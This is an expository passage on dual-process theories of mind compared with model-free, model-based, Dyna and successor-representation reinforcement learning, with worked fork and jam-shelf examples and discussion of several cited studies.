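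Their main evidence comes from experiments that affect one type of process more than the other. Many use invalid arguments with believable conclusions, like the earlier one about roses. In experiments from 1983, people accepted 71% of such arguments, but only 10% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. They accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

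Time pressure or a second task makes people less logical and more influenced by what they already believe. If the added difficulty only made people guess more, belief and logic would both have less influence. The results therefore show that judging by belief takes less time and attention than judging by logic. They are weaker evidence for two separate processes, because a single process that considered believability first and logical structure later would make the same errors if interrupted.

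Brain scans do not settle the question either. Evans and Stanovich cite studies in which different brain regions were active when people answered by belief than when they answered by logic. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* (Güss and Powell, 2026) cites a study in which people used the same brain networks whether they judged facial expressions intuitively or deliberately. The tasks were so different that both findings could be correct.

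In 2018 Evans, Stanovich and three co-authors, including De Neys, went further and wrote that dual-process theory does not require its features to occur together at all. Melnikoff and Bargh replied that a defining feature unrelated to anything else cannot generate predictions. They also quoted passages in which the same psychologists described Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding.

This is a strong reply to the 2018 claim but a weaker one to the 2013 paper, which does predict correlations and when they should disappear. For example, it predicts that people with higher cognitive ability will do better on an abstract logic puzzle, but not on a version whose familiar content points to the answer. Experiments have found roughly this pattern.

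If Melnikoff and Bargh are right, "System 1" does not name one kind of process, so it cannot correspond to a policy or anything else. Researchers could still ask whether a person looked up or computed a particular choice, but they could not infer the answer from the person's speed or lack of awareness.

If Evans and Stanovich are right, it is clearer what policies and planning should correspond to. A process that runs by itself once triggered resembles a policy, and one that uses working memory to simulate possibilities resembles a planner. Evans and Stanovich also list a contrast between decisions based on experience and decisions based on consequences, which is close to the contrast between model-free and model-based control. But they treat it only as a correlate of the two types, so the match would hold often rather than always. Like Kahneman's System 1, their Type 1 includes innate responses,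 so a trained policy matches only part of it.

### Between a cached value and a plan

The Dyna agent, which rehearsed its walks to the spoiled food before leaving home, repeats this cycle:

1. It takes an action, observes the reward and the next state, and updates the action's cached value.
2. It records in its world model what the action led to.
3. It picks a state and an action from memory, uses the model to predict the reward and the next state, and updates the cached value as if this had just happened.
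4. It repeats the third step *n* times before acting again.

Suppose the food is again behind a shed door, and nobody tells the agent when the food is gone. A model-free learner with a learning rate of 0.1 needed fourteen trips before the value of turning left fell below 6. A Dyna agent finds the shed empty on the first day, corrects its model and rehearses the trip every night. If each rehearsal changes the cached values as much as a real trip, the day it first turns right depends on how many times it rehearses each night.

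| Rehearsals per night | First day the agent goes right |
|---|---|
| **0** | Day 15 |
| **4** | Day 4 |
| **13** | Day 2 |

With no rehearsals, a Dyna agent behaves exactly like a model-free learner. With enough rehearsals and an accurate model, its cached values approach those a planner would compute. It does not change from one kind of agent into another at any point in between. But Dyna still differs clearly from a planner at the moment of choice, because it always acts by looking up a value. Collins and Cockburn (2020), in *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning*, note suggestions that the brain also learns offline in this way, between trials or during sleep.

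The successor representation, which Peter Dayan proposed in 1993, falls between a cached value and a plan in another way. The agent stores how often it expects to visit each state in the future, and stores the rewards separately. It then calculates the value of a state as

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

Here M(s, s′) is the expected number of future visits to s′ if the agent starts from s and follows its current policy, and R(s′) is the reward in s′. Most versions give later visits less weight, which is unnecessary in this example. The agent can store the same kind of forecast for an action.

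Suppose the left path crosses a bridge and leads to an orchard with food worth 10, while the right path leads to a field with food worth 6. There is also an empty quarry, which the agent never visits. It has learned these expected visits:

| | Bridge | Orchard | Field | Quarry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **After turning left** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **After turning right** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Reward there** | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |

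Turning left is worth 1 × 10 = 10 and turning right is worth 1 × 6 = 6. If the agent hears that the orchard's food has spoiled, it changes the orchard's reward to 0. Turning left is then worth 0, so the agent goes right that same day without searching through future steps.

Now suppose the food is still good, but the road beyond the bridge leads to the quarry instead. The agent hears about this and corrects its forecast for the bridge. But its forecast for turning left still includes one visit to the orchard, and it has no record that this visit depended on the bridge. Turning left therefore still appears to be worth 10. The forecast changes only as the agent walks the path:

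M(left, orchard) ← M(left, orchard) + α × [M(bridge, orchard) − M(left, orchard)]

The corrected forecast for the bridge includes no visits to the orchard, so with α = 0.1 each trip reduces the expected orchard visits after turning left by 10%. After five trips the expected number is 0.59, so turning left is worth 5.9 and the agent goes right on the sixth day. A planner would have gone right on the first day, because it would only have had to change one road on its map.

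The successor representation can also miss a new reward, because its forecasts are based on the agent's old policy. Suppose a side road beyond the bridge leads to a mill that the agent never visits. If food worth 20 appears at the mill, the agent still expects no visits there, so it still values turning left at only 10. A planner would consider taking the side road.

| Agent | The orchard's food spoils | The road beyond the bridge changes |
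|---|---|---|
| **Cached values** | Needs new trips | Needs new trips |
| **Successor representation** | Adapts at once | Needs new trips |
| **Dyna** | Adapts after rehearsal | Adapts after rehearsal |
| **Planner** | Adapts at once | Adapts at once |

A rat that used a successor representation could therefore pass a devaluation test without planning. To distinguish it from a planner, an experimenter would have to change where an action leads rather than what the outcome is worth. O'Reilly, Nair and colleagues (2020) observe in *How Sequential Interactive Processing Within Frontostriatal Loops Supports a Continuum* that such a system is much like an ordinary model-free learner, except that it uses information about outcomes. They warn that the distinction between model-based and model-free may lose much of its value if any trace of a model is enough to make a system model-based.

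### Different procedures with shared parts

Collins and Cockburn argue that even clear cases of model-free and model-based behaviour do not show that there are two separate mechanisms. A planner has to divide its experience into states, judge how rewarding each outcome is, remember where actions lead, search through the possibilities and turn values into a choice. An agent with cached values also has to divide its experience into states, judge rewards and turn values into choices. For example, both need to know that a slice of apple is worth more to a hungry animal.

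Working memory may also contribute to both kinds of behaviour. People need it to plan, but they can also use it to remember which option was rewarded on the last few trials. They may then learn from reward so fast that a model-free learner with a high learning rate fits their choices well. Collins and Cockburn think learning that depends on dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, is probably much slower. In that case, part of what looks like model-free learning in an experiment relies on the same limited resource as planning.

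How an animal divides its experience into states can matter just as much. An animal that has stopped pressing a lever because the food ran out can quickly return to its old rate when the food comes back. If it had only one cached value for pressing, that value would have to rise as gradually as it fell. But if the animal learned a separate value for the period without food, it only has to recognise that the old situation has returned, and can change its behaviour quickly without planning or relearning the value.

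These shared parts make it hard to interpret the weight *w* in the two-step task. If a second task or a drug lowers *w*, the person may have forgotten the goal, used the wrong model or made a mistake in the search. All of these appear in the analysis as less model-based control. Collins and Cockburn therefore recommend studying the components directly rather than asking how model-based a person is.

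They also object to treating all the popular divisions of the mind as the same one. The difference between emotional and calm decisions, for instance, has no counterpart in the definitions of model-free and model-based learning. Güss and Powell reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the vocabulary of dual-process theory. They used a language model to compare definitions of fast-thinking terms, such as "automatic", "intuitive" and "Type 1", with one another, and did the same for slow-thinking terms, such as "controlled" and "deliberate". The similarity scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. But they did not compare the fast terms with the slow ones, so it is unclear how high two opposite definitions would have scored. Even if psychologists define the terms alike, the processes they study may differ.

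Two procedures can share parts and still be different. For example, looking up a bill's total differs from adding it up, even if both require reading the same numbers. Collins and Cockburn accept the model-free/model-based division as a useful high-level description. Their argument is strongest against the assumption that each procedure has its own machinery in the brain, which experimenters can strengthen or weaken as a unit.

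O'Reilly and colleagues propose that a single system produces both habits and deliberate choices. In their computer model of the brain, one component proposes a plan, another can predict its result, and a third accepts or rejects it. If the third rejects the plan, the cycle repeats with a new one. When time is short or little is at stake, the system can accept the first plan without predicting its result, and the choice looks like a habit. A difficult decision takes many cycles, so a Type 2 decision consists of many Type 1 decisions, much as a language model's chain of thought consists of many passes through one network.

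The number of cycles gives a natural scale from habit to deliberation, but there is a sharp difference between making no prediction and making one. At the fork, an agent that accepts its first proposal walks to the spoiled food, while an agent that makes one accurate prediction goes right.

### Why might an agent need two policies?

The best reply on behalf of two processes would explain why a mind should have them at all. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle*, offer such an explanation. The principle in their title holds that the best model of some data is the one that minimizes

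L(model) + L(data | model)

L is the length of a description in bits. A complicated model takes many bits to describe, and a model that is too simple makes many errors, which add bits to the second term. The best model captures the regular patterns in the data but not the accidental ones, so it should also work well in new situations.

Moskovitz and colleagues apply this principle to an agent's own behaviour. Their agent has a simple default policy π₀ and a control policy π, which has the final say over every action. Training maximizes

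expected reward − λ × [L(π₀) + L(π | π₀)]

L(π₀) measures the complexity of the default policy, and L(π | π₀) measures how far the control policy departs from it. The weight λ sets how much reward the agent will give up to save one bit. The default policy learns to predict what the control policy does, so it is a distilled copy, compressed to keep only the most useful patterns.

In the fork example, this formula can produce a habit. If the control policy is certain to take an action, the penalty for departing from the default is −log₂ π₀(action) bits. Let λ be 1, so each bit subtracts 1 from the reward, and suppose that after moderate practice the default policy turns left 90% of the time. When the food on the left spoils, going right earns a reward of 6 minus a penalty of 3.3, which leaves 2.7. Going left earns nothing and has a penalty of 0.15, so the agent goes right. After long practice,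 the default policy might turn left 99% of the time. The penalty for going right is then 6.6, which exceeds the reward of 6, so an agent that has to commit to one path keeps going left.

Moskovitz and colleagues built both policies as identical recurrent neural networks with the same inputs and added noise to the default network in a way that penalized complexity. They then trained the agent on tasks from three areas of psychology and compared its behaviour with general patterns in results from people and animals.

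In one task, a cue indicated which of two goals the agent should walk to, and one goal was cued more often than the other. The complete agent reached both goals. With the control network removed, it always went to the more frequent goal, much as people with damage to the prefrontal cortex tend to go to familiar places. The default network also received the cue but had learned to ignore it, because ignoring it kept the policy simpler.

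The agent also reproduced results from the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. The default policy favoured reading the word, and the control policy overrode it. The agent took longer on these conflicting words, as people do, and when given a choice between two versions of the task, it preferred the one with fewer of them. The model therefore explains people's avoidance of mental effort as the result of a penalty for overriding the default.

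In tasks with rewards, the agent tended to repeat its previous choices whether or not they had been rewarded, as rats do. After long training, it also took longer to give up a rewarded action once the reward began to arrive whether or not it acted. Removing the default policy reduced this effect. In a task modelled on everyday judgment, the default policy relied on a single feature of each option. When the penalty for departing from the default was small enough, the control policy weighed all the features, while the default policy still relied on one.

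The evidence that these two policies correspond to model-free and model-based control is weaker. On a modified two-step task, the control policy looked model-based and the default policy looked model-free, but only with carefully chosen settings. Moskovitz and colleagues found mixed patterns in most of the settings they tried, and either policy could show either pattern. They regard this as an advantage because people and animals show mixtures too. But it means the principle predicts only that one policy will be simpler than the other, not that one will be model-free and the other will plan.

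The theory does not prove that a mind needs exactly two processes, because its formula starts with two policies and training determines only how they divide the work. Moskovitz and colleagues say they could extend the design to more levels, and call the two-way division "almost certainly a simplification". The design does not require the control policy to simulate the future, although a recurrent network can learn to do so. If the theory is right, System 2 is mainly a more flexible policy that overrides a simpler one, and planning is one thing it may learn to do.

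### What would two systems predict about choices?

The economists Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, ask whether two systems would leave a recognisable pattern in people's choices. In their model, the probability of choosing option *x* from a set *S* is

P(x, S) = (1 − α) × w(x) / Σ w(y) + α × [1 if x is the best option in S, otherwise 0]

The sum covers every option *y* in the set. With probability α, System 2 decides and takes the best option. Otherwise System 1 chooses at random by Luce's rule, in which an option's chance is proportional to its weight *w*. The weight reflects how attractive or noticeable the option is, which may have little to do with how good it is. If the weights are exp(β × Q), this is the softmax rule that modellers use for the two-step task, so System 1 here is a policy with random choices.

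Suppose a shop sells four jams. The best has a plain label and a weight of 0.1, while the other three have bright labels and a weight of 0.3 each. System 2 decides one time in five. The table gives the choice probabilities when the plain jam is on a shelf with one, two or all three of the others.

| Jams on the shelf | Plain jam | Each bright jam |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 40% | 60% |
| **3** | 31% | 34% |
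| **4** | 28% | 24% |

The plain jam is the least popular on the two smaller shelves but the most popular on the largest. Each additional jam takes some of System 1's choices, but the plain jam still gets its full 20% from System 2. Luce's rule alone cannot produce this reversal, because it keeps the ratio between two options the same whatever else is on the shelf. An analyst who relied on the smaller shelves would conclude that people like the plain jam least, even though they choose it when they think.

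Masatlioglu and Vu prove that, if the model is correct, choices from sets of two and three options are enough to recover α, the weights, and System 2's ranking. They also report that the model fitted data on choices between earlier and later rewards better than several standard models, including logit, which is based on Luce's rule. So a dual-process theory can make predictions that some simpler theories cannot, which partly answers Melnikoff and Bargh.

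However, the same formula can describe a person who sometimes remembers which jam was best and otherwise picks at random. Masatlioglu and Vu suggest this interpretation themselves, along with one in which the person sometimes follows a recommendation. Neither requires a slow, deliberating system. The formula also does not specify how System 2 finds the best option, so System 2 need not plan. Hurrying people or giving them digits to remember could test the dual-process interpretation. If α measures deliberation, it should fall while the weights stay about the same.
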